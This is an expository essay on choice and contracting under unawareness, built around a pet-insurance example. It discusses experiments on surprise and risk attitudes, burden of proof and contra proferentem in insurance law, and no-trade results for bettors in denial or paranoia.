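A buyer who has never heard of any dog disease has no obvious way to estimate p. Decision theorists have instead asked what we can infer from a person's choices about her attitude to things she can't name.

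Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, consider people who expect to learn of things they can't imagine now. They state conditions on such a person's choices under which she acts as if she assigned a probability to discovering an unknown consequence and a utility to such consequences, though she can't imagine them and they may not exist. She can then calculate an expected utility in the usual way. The theory is in the spirit of their earlier idea, reverse Bayesianism, that when someone becomes aware of something new, the possibilities she already had in mind keep their relative odds. Filiz-Ozbay puts the same condition on her unsuspecting buyer's beliefs.

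So the buyer may refuse a deal because he thinks a surprise is likely or because he thinks it would be very bad. The square-root buyer, for example, faces a premium of 33.3 cents. If he values an unimagined problem with the policy as if it made the policy worthless, he accepts if its probability is at most 9 per cent. If he values it as if it would certainly leave him with 67 cents, he accepts only if its probability is at most 3 per cent. If he expects surprises to be no worse than having no insurance, he accepts however likely they are.

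It also matters which choices the surprise could affect. Suppose the buyer believes that something unimaginable may happen to him this year, and that it is equally likely and equally bad whether or not he signs. This possibility lowers the value of both choices by the same amount, so he should buy whenever he would have bought without it. A general sense that the world is full of unknowns is therefore a reason to refuse insurance only if he thinks the policy itself exposes him to them.

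He may also dislike the unknown for its own sake. *A Representation Result for Choice under Conscious Unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2011) models people who know that they are unaware of some things, and characterises ignorance aversion, which is roughly a dislike of uncertainty that comes from factors one is unaware of. A pet owner with this aversion might prefer the familiar risk of a vet's bill to a policy full of strange names, even if he thought the policy was probably fair, and even if his own vet had chosen the names.

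These attitudes don't require an opponent, so they are easier to apply than a game, but they can mislead the buyer when he has one. Suppose he always gives an unpleasant surprise a 5 per cent chance. He will then pay 33.3 cents for the one-name policy even if every insurer who offers it has an empty disease and cheats every time. In the game, he would revise the 5 per cent after asking who would want to make that offer. Karni and Vierø's theory allows him to use a higher probability for a policy that an insurer drafted, but he has to get that probability by thinking about the insurer.

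### Learning from past surprises

Experience is a more ordinary source of suspicion. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, show that under the standard logical treatment of belief and awareness, a player can't believe that there are propositions he is unaware of. They argue that a person with limited powers of reasoning may still have inductive support for believing this, because he has been surprised before and can see that other people are unaware of things. For example, an owner whose neighbour has never heard of an exclusion in her policy may reasonably wonder what he has missed in his.

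In Board and Chung's model, by contrast, a person can know that he is missing something, because the claim does not refer to any particular item. The difference has little effect on someone deciding whether to sign, since he still needs to judge how likely a bad surprise is, whether he calls his view knowledge or a well-supported guess.

Laplace's rule of succession is one simple way to turn a record of surprises into a probability, though Grant and Quiggin's argument does not depend on it. After s bad surprises in n cases, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next case will bring one. Someone with no experience starts at one half, which is far too high for the deal to go through. The square-root buyer needs nine policies in a row without a bad surprise before the probability falls to 0.09 and he accepts a premium of 33.3 cents. The logarithmic buyer needs five. If one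 policy in ten has turned out to be worthless, the probability is 0.17 and neither will buy full insurance at that price.

The buyer learns whether a policy is honest only when he has a loss, because honest and worthless policies both pay nothing in a good year. If he has a loss in one year out of three, he would have to buy insurance for 27 years on average to see nine honest payments. But if he had started out so suspicious, he would have bought none of those policies and would have to learn from other people's claims instead.

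A good record can also mislead him. The insurers who paid in the past may have had no empty diseases or wanted his repeat business. If a new insurer has an empty disease and plans to sell only once, she earns most by cheating him, and he has no past surprise to make him suspicious.

### Subjects who turned down $6

The earlier experiment with the sure $6 is some evidence that people act on a belief in options they can't see. Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, used a disk with five equal sectors, two black and three white, with one white sector between the two black ones. Two players each picked a sector, and each won $10 if they picked the same one. Between the two choices, the experimenter might turn the disk over or rotate it, so the players could not agree on "the top sector" or "the one on the left".

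A player who notices that one white sector is unique can pick it and win for certain if her partner does the same. A player who sees only two colours does best to pick black. She then wins half the time if her partner also picks black, which is worth $5.

In two sessions, some subjects could take $6 instead of playing. Their partners knew about this option in the first session but not in the second.

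| | Partners knew | Partners didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects with the choice | 77 | 80 |
| Took the $6 | 36 | 46 |
| Played and picked the unique sector | 24 | 12 |
| Played and picked black | 15 | 22 |
| Played and picked another white sector | 2 | 0 |

The 37 subjects who turned down $6 and then picked black made a puzzling choice, because they could not expect more than $5 even if their partners were certain to pick black too. Many partners didn't, so black was worth only about $2.01 on average in the first session and $3.50 in the second.

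Blume and Gneezy suggest that these subjects hoped to find a better strategy. The subjects would not have needed much optimism to turn down the $6. If they expected to win for certain after finding the strategy and to earn $5 otherwise, a one in five chance of finding it would have been enough.

Another part of the experiment suggests that such a hope was not foolish. Some subjects first played against themselves, trying to pick the same sector twice, and got no feedback. When they then played with a partner, 24 of 30 picked the unique sector, compared with 11 of 30 who had started with a partner. Many seem to have found the answer by thinking about the game from both sides.

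Blume and Gneezy also say that some subjects may simply have wanted to gamble for the $10. Pure carelessness is less likely, because hardly anyone who turned down the $6 picked one of the other white sectors. To tell gamblers from people waiting for an insight, the experimenters would have had to ask subjects what they were hoping for, or offer them the same odds in a game with nothing to discover.

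Even if the first explanation is right, these subjects expected the unknown to help them, and their partners wanted them to succeed because both players won or lost together. In Karni and Vierø's terms, the subjects gave the unknown a high value, so believing in unseen options made them accept a risk. A buyer facing an insurer has reason to give the unknown a low value, which is why the same belief makes the pet owner refuse a contract.

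### Subjects who met hidden payments

The theories also need an assumption about whether a surprise changes a person's attitude to risk in general. Karni and Vierø assume that it doesn't, and use this to connect a person's choices before and after she becomes aware of something. Ma and Schipper tested the assumption on 437 participants at the University of California, Davis, in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?* (2017).

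Each participant made 48 choices between a lottery and a certain payment of $9 to $16.50, in three phases of 16. The first and third phases used the same fully described lottery, with prizes from $0 to $21 and an average of $13.39. The second phase used a different lottery, with prizes of $0, $8, $14, $20 and $25 and an average of $13. What participants learned about this second lottery depended on their group:

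- The control group saw all five prizes and how likely each was relative to the others.
- A second group saw only the $14, $20 and $25 prizes, with no hint that there were any others.
- A third group saw the same three prizes and two columns of question marks, so they knew that two prizes were hidden.
- A fourth group saw the three prizes and a sign that more were hidden, but not how many.
- A fifth group saw all five prizes but not how likely the $0 and $8 prizes were.

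The lottery paid $0 or $8 almost a third of the time, but the second group's display hid those prizes at first. Anyone in that group who took the display at face value would have thought that the lottery paid at least $14 and averaged $17.32. When a hidden prize came up, the screen announced a surprise and showed that prize from then on.

Ma and Schipper then compared how much each group valued the lottery in the third phase, and how much this value had changed since the first phase. They found no significant effect of hidden prizes, whether or not participants had known that prizes were hidden or how many. The only significant difference was in the fifth group, where no prize was hidden. It appeared in the comparison between phases, and only among the participants whose choices were consistent in both phases, about a third of the total.

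The result surprised Ma and Schipper, who had expected an effect. They call their test weak because it used one lottery and a mild surprise. A reviewer also pointed out that the question marks were to the right of the known prizes, which may have led some participants to expect the hidden prizes to be larger.

An earlier experiment found the opposite. In *Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion*, Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2016) first gave participants lotteries whose descriptions varied in completeness, then gave everyone fully described ones. Those who had known least about the first lotteries chose more cautiously afterwards. The effect also appeared when the surprises were pleasant, so participants hadn't simply learned that hidden things are bad.

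Ma and Schipper suspect that the design produced this result. The first lotteries had seven prizes and the later ones only two, so participants who had encountered hidden prizes may have thought the later lotteries also had some. If so, the experiment is weak evidence on whether surprises change people's taste for risk, but better evidence for Grant and Quiggin's idea that people who have been surprised expect more surprises. It would also mean that a full description did not fully reassure participants, so an honest insurer might not be able to fully reassure buyers by describing everything in the contract.

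Nobody profited from hiding a bad prize in either lottery experiment. The experimenters fixed the lotteries in advance, and participants had no rival whose motives they had to consider. Ma and Schipper's hypotheses also concern the phases in which nothing was hidden, whereas the pet owner has to decide before he knows what the names mean.

A direct test of the buyer's fear of the seller would change only who chooses the hidden term. For example, a subject could have $20 and a one in three chance of losing $10, and could buy a policy for $3.50 that names one of 20 unfamiliar symbols. Nineteen of the symbols pay $10 if the loss occurs, and one never pays. If a computer picks the symbol at random, a buyer with square-root utility should accept, but only barely. If another subject picks it and keeps the premium minus any payment, the buyer should refuse. A subject who refused in both cases would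 be showing dislike of unfamiliar symbols or of the remaining risk, rather than fear of the seller. The experimenter could then tell some subjects only that there might be a worthless symbol, and measure how small the chance of one has to be before they buy.

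## Who must prove the claim, and how courts read unclear words

Whether a named item is worthless to the buyer depends partly on the courts, which decide who has to prove a claim and what a policy means when people read it differently.

### If the buyer had to prove his claim

The insurer in Board and Chung's game doesn't invent a disease, because she must disprove the buyer's claim to avoid paying, and she can't prove anything about a disease that isn't real. The table shows her average profit in dollars, at a premium of 5/9, for the earlier example with three states. In that example, b triggers payment exactly when the buyer has his loss, a triggers it more often, and c is only a name. The last column reverses the burden of proof, so she pays only if the buyer proves that the item triggered.

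| Item named | Insurer must disprove the claim | Buyer must prove the claim |
|---|---|---|
| b | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| a | −1/9 | −1/9 |
| c, which does not exist | −4/9 | 5/9 |

If the buyer bears the burden of proof instead, the insurer names c and keeps the whole premium, because the buyer can't prove anything about a disease that doesn't exist. The buyer can work this out, so he refuses the deal.

Better wording would not help the buyer if the insurer can choose from all conceivable items instead of only the real ones, because the insurer can then fill every blank in any contract with invented names. The buyer can prove his claim only if logic alone makes the sentence true, as in "Barney catches ___ or Barney does not catch ___". A contract like that pays in every state, so it is useless as insurance, and every other contract form has a version that never pays. The rich-object assumption therefore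 always holds, and the buyer gets no insurance whatever diseases exist. A longer list of diseases doesn't help either. A policy that named two diseases protected an owner facing one empty disease, but now the insurer could invent both.

(This argument holds the buyer to the same standard of evidence as the insurer. If the court took it for granted that no dog catches an invented disease, he could still win a claim under "Barney does not catch ___".)

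The number of real items therefore matters in Board and Chung's theorem only because the insurer has the burden of proof. If the buyer had it, she would always have more worthless names available, however few real items there were.

Requiring the insurer to disprove claims can be expensive, because she may fail to disprove a false one. Suppose the pet owner has $100 and an even chance of losing $64. He understands every word of his policy and claims every year, whether or not he has a loss. The table compares two kinds of mistake, using square-root utility as before.

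| | Average payout | Most he would pay | Gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court makes no mistakes | $32.00 | $36.00 | $4.00 |
| The insurer fails to disprove one false claim in ten | $35.20 | $38.66 | $3.46 |
| The owner fails to prove one true claim in ten | $28.80 | $31.05 | $2.25 |

A payment the owner doesn't need wastes some of the gain, but losing both the $64 and the premium hurts him more. So on these figures the insurer should have the burden of proof, even if the owner is aware of everything. If false claims were much harder to disprove than true claims were to prove, it could be better to give the owner the burden.

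### How American law divides the burden

In American law, the burden of proof depends on the type of insurance policy. A named-peril policy covers losses from listed causes, such as fire or vandalism, while an all-risk policy covers any accidental loss unless an exclusion applies. Generally, the policyholder must prove the cause under a named-peril policy, and the insurer must prove the exclusion under an all-risk policy, according to the Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog's *Burdens of Proof Differ for Named Peril Coverage Versus All Risk Coverage*. One of its examples is a vandalism claim in which a tenant may have poured grease on a floor. The damage counts as vandalism only if the policyholder can prove that somebody did it on purpose.

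Under an all-risk policy, he would have less to prove. A New York court quoted in the same blog's *Who Has the Burden to Prove the Cause of Property Damage* requires proof only of the policy, an insurable interest in the property and an accidental loss, and calls this burden "relatively light". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the same distinction when it held that a trial court was wrong to make policyholders named Barger prove that wind or hail caused some of the damage to their roof. Their cover was all-risk, so once they had shown accidental physical damage, their insurer, State Farm, had to prove that an exclusion applied.

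Some policies combine all-risk cover with cover for listed causes only. JD Supra's *Hybrid Property Policies* describes a case in which a family's house collapsed. Their policy was generally all-risk but covered collapse only from listed causes, so they had to prove that one of those causes had led to the collapse.

Named-peril cover is close to the game with the burden reversed, yet people buy it, probably because they know the words fire, theft and hail, so the insurer can't swap them for invented perils without the buyer noticing. In many cases, the insurer also needs a regulator's approval for her standard form. A list of diseases that most owners have never heard of is riskier, though a regulator could easily find the invented ones by checking the list against a veterinary textbook.

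All-risk cover lets the owner understand the main promise without knowing any disease names, because the unfamiliar names appear only in the exclusions. The insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, so an invented one is useless to her. If the owner had to prove that *no* exclusion applied, a single invented one would defeat every claim, because he could never prove that something other than the invented disease had made his dog ill. But the insurer can still exclude the real diseases that dogs often catch.

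Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 48.205.050*, a pet insurer may exclude conditions the animal already had, but must prove that the exclusion applies to the condition in the claim. Maryland's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has the same rule. So does the model act that American state insurance regulators published in 2022, according to BenefitsPRO (2022). These rules help an owner who doesn't understand his vet's diagnosis and couldn't prove when the illness began.

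*The Unpredictability of Insurance Interpretation* (Boardman, 2019) explains that the policyholder usually must first prove that the policy covers his loss, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. A policy can also contain exceptions to its exclusions, and it is less obvious who must prove those. The California Supreme Court split four to three on this question in *Aydin Corp. v. First State Ins. Co.* (1998), which involved an exception to a pollution exclusion.

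### When people read the words differently

The Restatement of the Law of Liability Insurance, a summary of American law that Open Casebook's *Contract Interpretation* reproduces, gives an example of words without a plain meaning. A tour company's insurance policy excludes injuries during "any sports or athletic activity", and a customer drowns while snorkelling on a nature tour. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers snorkelling, though the same words would clearly exclude injuries in a game of touch football.

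Many courts settle such disputes by *contra proferentem*, the rule that unclear words count against whoever drafted them. Board and Chung model it with a society of two groups, each with its own reading of every predicate, such as "is flooded". Under contra proferentem, the insurer must pay if what the policy describes happened on either reading. Under the opposite rule, which they invent for comparison, she must pay only if it happened on both. Only the words that describe the items are in dispute, and the items' names are clear.

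Two groups are a simplification, but readers disagree even about clear language. Boardman reports a survey in which Omri Ben-Shahar and Lior Strahilevitz asked people to apply an unambiguous policy to simple facts. Sixty-five per cent of respondents correctly said that the policy did not cover the loss, 22 per cent thought it did, and 13 per cent were completely uncertain.

In Board and Chung's first example, a basement is under deep water in state 1 and merely wet in state 2. Everybody would call it flooded in state 1, but only one group would in state 2.

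| The policy pays if the basement is | Contra proferentem | The opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| flooded | in both states | in state 1 |
| not flooded | in state 2 | never |

Under contra proferentem, an owner with a loss only in state 2 can insure fully by buying the policy that pays if the basement is not flooded. An owner with a loss only in state 1 can't insure at all, because every available contract pays in both states, in neither, or only in state 2. Under the opposite rule, the second owner can insure fully and the first can't.

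Proposition 4 of their paper extends this symmetry to every contract language of this kind. Putting "not" in front of any contract's triggering sentence creates a new contract that, under contra proferentem, pays unless both readings agree that the original event happened. The new contract therefore pays in exactly the states where the original would *not* have paid under the opposite rule. So for each set of states in which a contract can pay under one rule, there is a contract that pays in exactly the remaining states under the other. Both rules therefore allow the same number of sets, so neither can allow all of the other's sets plus more.

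So contra proferentem has no systematic advantage if both sides understand every item. The same is true if the items had merely slipped the buyer's mind and the contract reminds him of them. But an equal number of insurable losses doesn't make the two rules equally useful. Suppose that there is also a third state, in which the basement is dry, and that most owners have a loss whenever there is any water. "Flooded" then describes their loss exactly under contra proferentem, but leaves out the wet basement under the opposite rule. Board and Chung accept that nobody can rank the rules without knowing which losses are more likely, but a court may well know which are.

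### Swapping names when the words are unclear

The symmetry breaks down if the buyer doesn't understand the names. The insurer can then choose whichever item costs her least, and her choice depends on how the court reads the words that go with it. Board and Chung's second example has two states, two real items, a and b, and one unclear predicate, P. The table shows when each item is P on each reading, and when a policy of the form "___ is P" would pay. (The published text misprints a few of the item labels.)

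| Item | First reading | Second reading | Policy pays under contra proferentem | Policy pays under the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | state 1 | never | state 1 | never |
| b | state 2 | both states | both states | state 2 |

Suppose the two states are equally likely and the pet owner loses his $64 in state 1. Under contra proferentem, a policy that pays $64 costs the insurer $32 on average if she names a and $64 if she names b. She names a, which gives him the policy he needs, and he can safely pay up to $36 without knowing what a is. Under the opposite rule, she would name a again because it costs her nothing, but the policy would never pay, so he refuses it.

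Longer contracts don't help him under the opposite rule. In state 1 on the first reading, a is P and b isn't. In state 1 on the second reading, and in state 2 on both readings, b is P and a isn't. A contract naming both items can therefore pay in either state only if it is true in this second pattern. If it is true in both patterns, it always pays. If it is false in at least one, the insurer can arrange the two names so that it is false in the second pattern, and it never pays. The same goes for a policy with one name, since she can put a in "___ is P" and b in "___ is not P".

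The rich-object assumption therefore holds under the opposite rule with only two real items. If the court requires both readings to agree, unawareness can block all insurance even without many unforeseen possibilities.

Contra proferentem doesn't help every buyer. If the owner had his loss in state 2 instead, no contract would describe it under this rule, even if he understood both names. Under the opposite rule, a contract naming b would describe it exactly, but the insurer would name a, so the owner would still be uninsured.

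The rule also makes no difference when the policy's words are clear. If every reading of a policy covers only a disease that no dog catches, the policy is as worthless under contra proferentem as under any other rule.

### A gap in the proof

Board and Chung claim that the rich-object assumption is least likely to hold under contra proferentem. According to Proposition 7, if the assumption holds under contra proferentem, it also holds under the opposite rule. Proposition 8 extends this to any rule by which the court picks one of the two readings for each contract.

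Their whole proof is that a contract pays under contra proferentem in every state where it would pay under the opposite rule. A contract that never pays under contra proferentem therefore never pays under the opposite rule either. This covers only part of the assumption, because the assumption also exempts contracts that pay in every state. A contract that always pays under contra proferentem is exempt, but it may pay only sometimes under the opposite rule. It would then need a worthless version, and the proof doesn't show that one exists.

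A counterexample that is not in their paper shows that this gap matters. It has two states and one unclear predicate, P. The real items are b and infinitely many others, a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. On the broad reading, every item is P in both states. On the narrow reading, every a is P in both states, but b is P only in state 1. For example, "P" could mean that Barney "carries" a disease, where some people count the faintest trace and others count only an infection that a vet can detect.

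| The policy pays if | Contra proferentem | The opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| b is P | in both states | in state 1 |
| a₁ is P | in both states | in both states |
| b is not P | in state 2 | never |
| a₁ is not P | never | never |

Under contra proferentem, the assumption holds. If a contract's triggering sentence would be true if every item it named were P, then it is true in both states on the broad reading, and the contract always pays. Otherwise, the insurer can fill every blank with a different a, however long the contract, because the supply of a's is endless. These items are P in both states on both readings, so the sentence is always false and the contract never pays. The buyer therefore gets no insurance in any equilibrium.

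Under the opposite rule, the assumption fails, because "b is P" pays only in state 1 and no policy of that form is worthless. Suppose the pet owner loses $64 in state 1, which has an even chance of occurring. The insurer pays $32 on average if she names b and $64 if she names any of the a's, so she names b, and the owner can insure in full for up to $36.

This contradicts Proposition 7. It also contradicts Proposition 8, because a court that always adopted the narrow reading would give the owner the same policy. (Contra proferentem itself can fall outside the class of rules in Proposition 8. If a policy pays only in state 1 on one reading and only in state 2 on the other, contra proferentem makes it pay in both states, which neither reading does.)

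Contra proferentem can make a policy pay too often. It adds states in which the insurer must pay, which helps a buyer whose policy would otherwise never pay. But if a policy already pays in exactly the right states, adding the remaining states makes it pay in every state, so it no longer provides any insurance.

The proof works, and both propositions are correct, if we add the condition that any contract that always pays under contra proferentem also always pays under the other rule. Any contract that never pays under contra proferentem never pays under the other rule either.

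The condition matters because it fails in both of Board and Chung's examples. In the basement example, a policy covering "flooded" always pays out under contra proferentem but only sometimes under the opposite rule, and the same is true of "b is P" in the example with two items. Their conclusions about those examples are still right, but the general proof doesn't establish them. The condition does hold if the basement example has a third, dry state, since nobody would then call the basement flooded in every state. Real policies are probably more like this, because a disputed word usually has some cases to which it clearly doesn't apply, though that alone doesn't guarantee the condition for long contracts.

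### Does the rule make insurers write clearly?

Lawyers usually defend contra proferentem on other grounds. The drafter chose the words, so she has a reason to write clearly if unclear words cost her money. Board and Chung trace this argument back to Francis Bacon but find it unconvincing, because the insurer can charge more for a clearer contract under any rule if it suits the buyer better. When the buyer understood every word of his policy, the insurer already had good reason to make it match his loss as closely as she could.

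This reply works only for buyers who read the policy before they pay, and the Restatement, too, assumes that consumers ordinarily don't. A buyer who hasn't seen the words can't pay more for clearer ones, so the insurer's main reason to improve them may be the threat of losing in court. But if buyers don't read the policy, Board and Chung's own argument for the rule is also weaker, because their buyer studies the contract form to decide whether to trust the insurer.

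In practice, the threat doesn't always work. Boardman describes American liability policies that covered damage to "tangible property". Businesses were claiming for lost computer data under these policies as early as 1983. Courts disagreed for years about whether data was tangible property, and some found the phrase unclear and ruled for the policyholder. It was 2001 before the organisation that drafts the industry's standard forms added a sentence stating that electronic data is not tangible property.

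Boardman offers several reasons for such delays. New wording can create new disputes, and it makes old claims data less useful for predicting losses. A court's ruling can make an unclear phrase more valuable to insurers, because they now know what it means in law. If they can afford the extra cover and their competitors face the same ruling, they may raise their premiums and keep the phrase. Policyholders then pay for cover that the wording doesn't reveal, and some never claim it. These examples and plausible motives show that the incentive can fail, but without a count of how often insurers rewrite their policies, they don't show that it usually does.

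The Restatement gives another reason for the rule, which doesn't depend on better drafting. Some unclear words are unavoidable, because a policy that dealt with every possible case would be too long to use. Somebody has to bear the risk that a court will read them unexpectedly, and an insurer can spread that risk over all her policyholders. The same reasoning favoured the pet owner when the court made mistakes about evidence, because a risk-averse buyer loses more from an unexpected refusal than a large insurer does from an unexpected payment.

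### What courts do with the rule today

Real courts don't accept every possible reading of a policy. Under the Restatement, the words must reasonably support the policyholder's reading, and even then the insurer can win by showing that a reasonable person in the policyholder's position would not have read the policy that way. In one of its examples, a policy also covers "Acme, 123 Main Street", where two companies called Acme have offices. Acme Logistics files a claim, but the insurer wins by showing that only Acme Products had any business with the main policyholder.

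Kenneth Abraham calls contra proferentem the first principle of insurance law in *A Theory of Insurance Policy Interpretation* (1996), but also notes that insurers very often win disputes over what their policies mean.

Courts apply the rule more strictly when the policyholder is a consumer. Schwarcz, in *Narrowing the Frame* (2025), contrasts two versions. In the weaker one, which the Restatement of Consumer Contracts adopts, the court turns to contra proferentem only if nothing else settles the meaning. In consumer insurance cases, many courts use the stronger version, which bars the insurer from using outside evidence, such as its marketing materials, to explain unclear words. Some courts award more than the policyholder could have expected. In a 1986 Minnesota case, the policy's terms on uninsured drivers contradicted each other, and the court allowed $25,000 of cover for each vehicle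 the company owned, or $1,675,000 in total.

The stronger version is closer to Board and Chung's rule, in which either reading is enough. It is also the most likely to make policies pay out too often.

Large companies get less protection in some courts. *Contra Proferentem*, a post on Policyholder Pulse, a blog for policyholders, cites several decisions in which courts refused to apply the rule because the buyer was a sophisticated business with lawyers and bargaining power. Boardman counts only a few jurisdictions with such an exception. The Washington Supreme Court rejected one in a case brought by Boeing, because small businesses had bought the same standard form and its words could not mean different things for different buyers. The Restatement also rejects a general exception, but it lets courts consider what a buyer with that policyholder's experience would have understood. The rule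 does not apply to terms that the two sides wrote together.

Board and Chung's theory suggests asking what the buyer understands, not how big he is. If he knows every item in the policy, they see no reason to prefer contra proferentem. But a company with excellent lawyers may still not know what the chemicals in a pollution exclusion are, and the insurer could swap one for another just as she could with a pet owner. She doesn't have to know more than the company overall. The company may know about many things she has never heard of, but she can't put those in the contract.

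The rule fits pet policies less neatly, because the difficulty is usually a name that a vet understands precisely and the owner doesn't understand at all. Boardman calls such terms "blank holes", which have one clear meaning for insurers and judges and none for most policyholders. They are not strictly ambiguous, but courts tend to treat them as if they were and rule for the policyholder. Boardman doubts that this is wise, because a buyer who notices such a term at least knows that he doesn't understand it, and the term may benefit him. For example, many home policies exclude mudslides but cover a fire that starts when a mudslide breaks a gas pipe. The clause that provides this cover is notoriously hard to follow, and insurers may drop it if courts keep ruling against them over it.

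Some insurers try to contract out of the rule with a clause telling the court not to favour either side. Policyholder Pulse considers it unfair to put such a clause in the small print, and reports that courts have not yet broadly tested whether it is valid. In Board and Chung's example with two items, a buyer who read the clause would have good reason to refuse the policy if he thought the court would now require both readings to agree. He could understand the clause because it names no diseases. The insurer would lose the sale, so she would do better to leave the clause out. Similarly, if the law required both readings to agree, she could attract him by promising that either would be enough, though the contract language in Board and Chung's model cannot express such a promise. A buyer who never reads the clause can't respond to it, so his protection depends on whether a court enforces it.

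## Bets between people who may be missing something

Insurance can leave both sides better off, but in a bet, whatever one side wins the other loses. Both sides can therefore want a bet only if they expect different things to happen. Board and Chung argue that some mistakes about one's own unawareness never lead to a bet, even between people who have different things in mind. Their argument extends the classical no-trade theorem.

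### The no-trade theorem

Suppose a card is equally likely to be high, middle or low. Ann learns only whether it is low, and Bob learns only whether it is high. They consider a bet in which Bob pays Ann $2 if the card is high, Ann pays Bob $2 if it is low, and nobody pays if it is middle. If the card is middle, Ann thinks it is middle or high and expects to win $1 on average. Bob thinks it is middle or low and also expects to win $1.

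But Ann can work out that Bob would refuse if the card were high, because he would know he would lose. So if he accepts, the card isn't high and she can't win. Bob can reason the same way about her. Once each knows that the other is willing, neither expects to gain anything.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose people start from the same probabilities (a common prior), never rule out the true state, and always know their own beliefs. Then it can't be common knowledge that both sides strictly want a bet. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

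Suppose it were common knowledge that Ann and Bob both expect to gain from the bet. Then there would be a set of states in which both always expect to gain and neither ever considers a state outside the set possible. Ann expects to gain whatever she learns within this set, so her average gain over the whole set is positive, and the same is true of Bob. But their gains add up to zero in every state, so their average gains can't both be positive.

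This doesn't rule out insurance. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) describes Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's 1982 version of the theorem, in which traders start from an allocation that no trade could improve before they learn anything. An uninsured pet owner starts from an allocation that a trade could still improve.

Without a common prior, the result can fail even if nobody makes a mistake. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that there are always differing priors that allow a commonly known trade, unless what the traders can verify meets a condition called threshold verifiability.

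People also have to draw the right conclusions from what they don't know. Suppose a ticket pays $1, $5, $7, $5 or $1 in five equally likely states. Its average value is $3.80, so an owner who learns nothing about the state will sell it for $4. The buyer considers states 1, 2 and 3 possible when the true state is 1 or 2, and states 3, 4 and 5 possible when it is 4 or 5. In state 3 she knows the state. She never rules out the true state, but she always values the ticket at $4.33 or more, so she will always pay $4. Her mistake is failing to notice that she would know if the state were 3. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) uses the same payoffs to show that people can speculate in a model with unawareness even though they share a prior.

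### Denial and paranoia

Board and Chung say a person lives in denial if she always believes there is nothing she is unaware of, and in paranoia if she always believes there is something. Either belief may be right or wrong. Since people can now hold false beliefs, the question is whether their willingness to bet can be common belief instead of common knowledge.

Suppose Dan and Pat have heard of only one dog disease, rabies. In state 1, rabies is the only dog disease that exists, and in state 2 there is another. If both are in denial, both are certain of state 1, even when the true state is 2. Neither will bet on state 2, so they have nothing to bet about. If both are in paranoia, they agree on state 2 instead, and again have nothing to bet about, even if they are both wrong.

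Corollary 15 of the paper extends this to more complicated cases. It rules out common belief that everyone strictly wants a bet, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and a common prior, and everyone always considers at least one state possible.
- Everyone has only real items in mind and is right about which items these are.
- Either everyone is in denial or everyone is in paranoia.
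- Anyone who is right about whether she is missing something does not rule out the true state and knows what she believes.

(The corollary also asks for a "regular" structure, but the paper doesn't define this word.)

The proof relies on a condition called terminal partitionality. It requires a core of states in which nobody is mistaken and nobody considers a state outside the core possible. In every other state, somebody must be certain that the true state is in the core, or be certain that somebody is certain of this, and so on.

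The classical theorem rules out a bet inside the core. Now suppose that in some state outside the core, Dan is certain that the true state is inside it. If the bettors' willingness to bet were common belief, Dan would believe that it was. It would then have to be common belief in some state in the core, which the theorem rules out. The same reasoning applies to anyone who is certain that somebody is in Dan's position, and it can be repeated for states further from the core.

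Denial leads towards such a core because a person in denial is mistaken only when there is a real item she doesn't have in mind. The states she considers possible contain only the items she has in mind, so they contain fewer real items than the true state. If somebody is also mistaken in one of those states, the states that person considers possible contain even fewer real items. This can't go on forever, because there are finitely many states.

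Board and Chung overlook one case in their proof. Suppose a vet knows of two diseases but can't tell whether Dan has heard of both. If he has, neither of them is mistaken, but the vet considers it possible that Dan has heard only of rabies and is wrongly certain that it is the only disease. The true state then can't be in the core, and nobody is certain that it is some other state, so terminal partitionality fails.

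The corollary still holds for denial. For a bet to be common belief, both sides must want it in every state that anyone considers possible, in every state that anyone considers possible in those states, and so on. A person in denial who isn't mistaken considers only states with the same real items as the true one, and a mistaken person considers only states with fewer real items. The states with the fewest real items among all those we can reach this way therefore form a core, and the classical theorem rules out the bet there.

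The corollary doesn't protect Dan from someone who knows more than he does. Suppose the vet always knows the true state, and it is state 2. She would happily bet Dan $1 that a second disease exists, and he would accept just as happily. Their willingness to bet isn't common belief, because Dan thinks the vet knows that there is no second disease and would refuse. If she offers the bet anyway, he may wonder why, or he may take it and lose his dollar. Filiz-Ozbay's unsuspecting insurance buyer faces a similar risk.

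### When one is in denial and the other in paranoia

Board and Chung leave to future research how people in denial and people in paranoia deal with each other. The example with two states shows that they can bet. Suppose the states are equally likely under the common prior, Dan is in denial, and Pat is in paranoia. They bet $1 on whether there is a disease that neither has heard of, and a vet will tell them the answer.

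| True state | Dan is certain of | Pat is certain of | Dan gets | Pat gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: only rabies is real | state 1 | state 2 | $1 | −$1 |
| 2: another disease is real | state 1 | state 2 | −$1 | $1 |

In both states, Dan and Pat each expect to win $1, so it is common belief that both want the bet. Dan knows that Pat is certain of a second disease but thinks she is wrong, and she thinks the same of him. They can both understand the bet because it doesn't name the disease.

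Dan and Pat each satisfy the corollary's conditions for their own type, but there is no core. Dan's mistake in state 2 leads to state 1, and Pat's mistake in state 1 leads back to state 2.

The bet depends only on Dan and Pat disagreeing about whether anything is hidden, so the number of hidden items makes no difference. If state 2 contained a million unknown diseases instead of one, they would make the same bet. In the insurance game, the number mattered because the insurer needed enough empty items to fill a worthless contract.

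The bet isn't a mutually beneficial deal, either. Suppose each person has $100 and square-root utility, and they bet $64. Each ends up with $164 or $36, so under the common prior each person's expected utility falls from 10 to 9.40. Each is certain of winning, so they would be willing to bet even more.

### Two people in paranoia can also bet

Board and Chung treat paranoia as the mirror image of denial. An important difference, though, is that someone in denial thinks she knows every real item, while someone in paranoia can be right that she is missing something without knowing how much.

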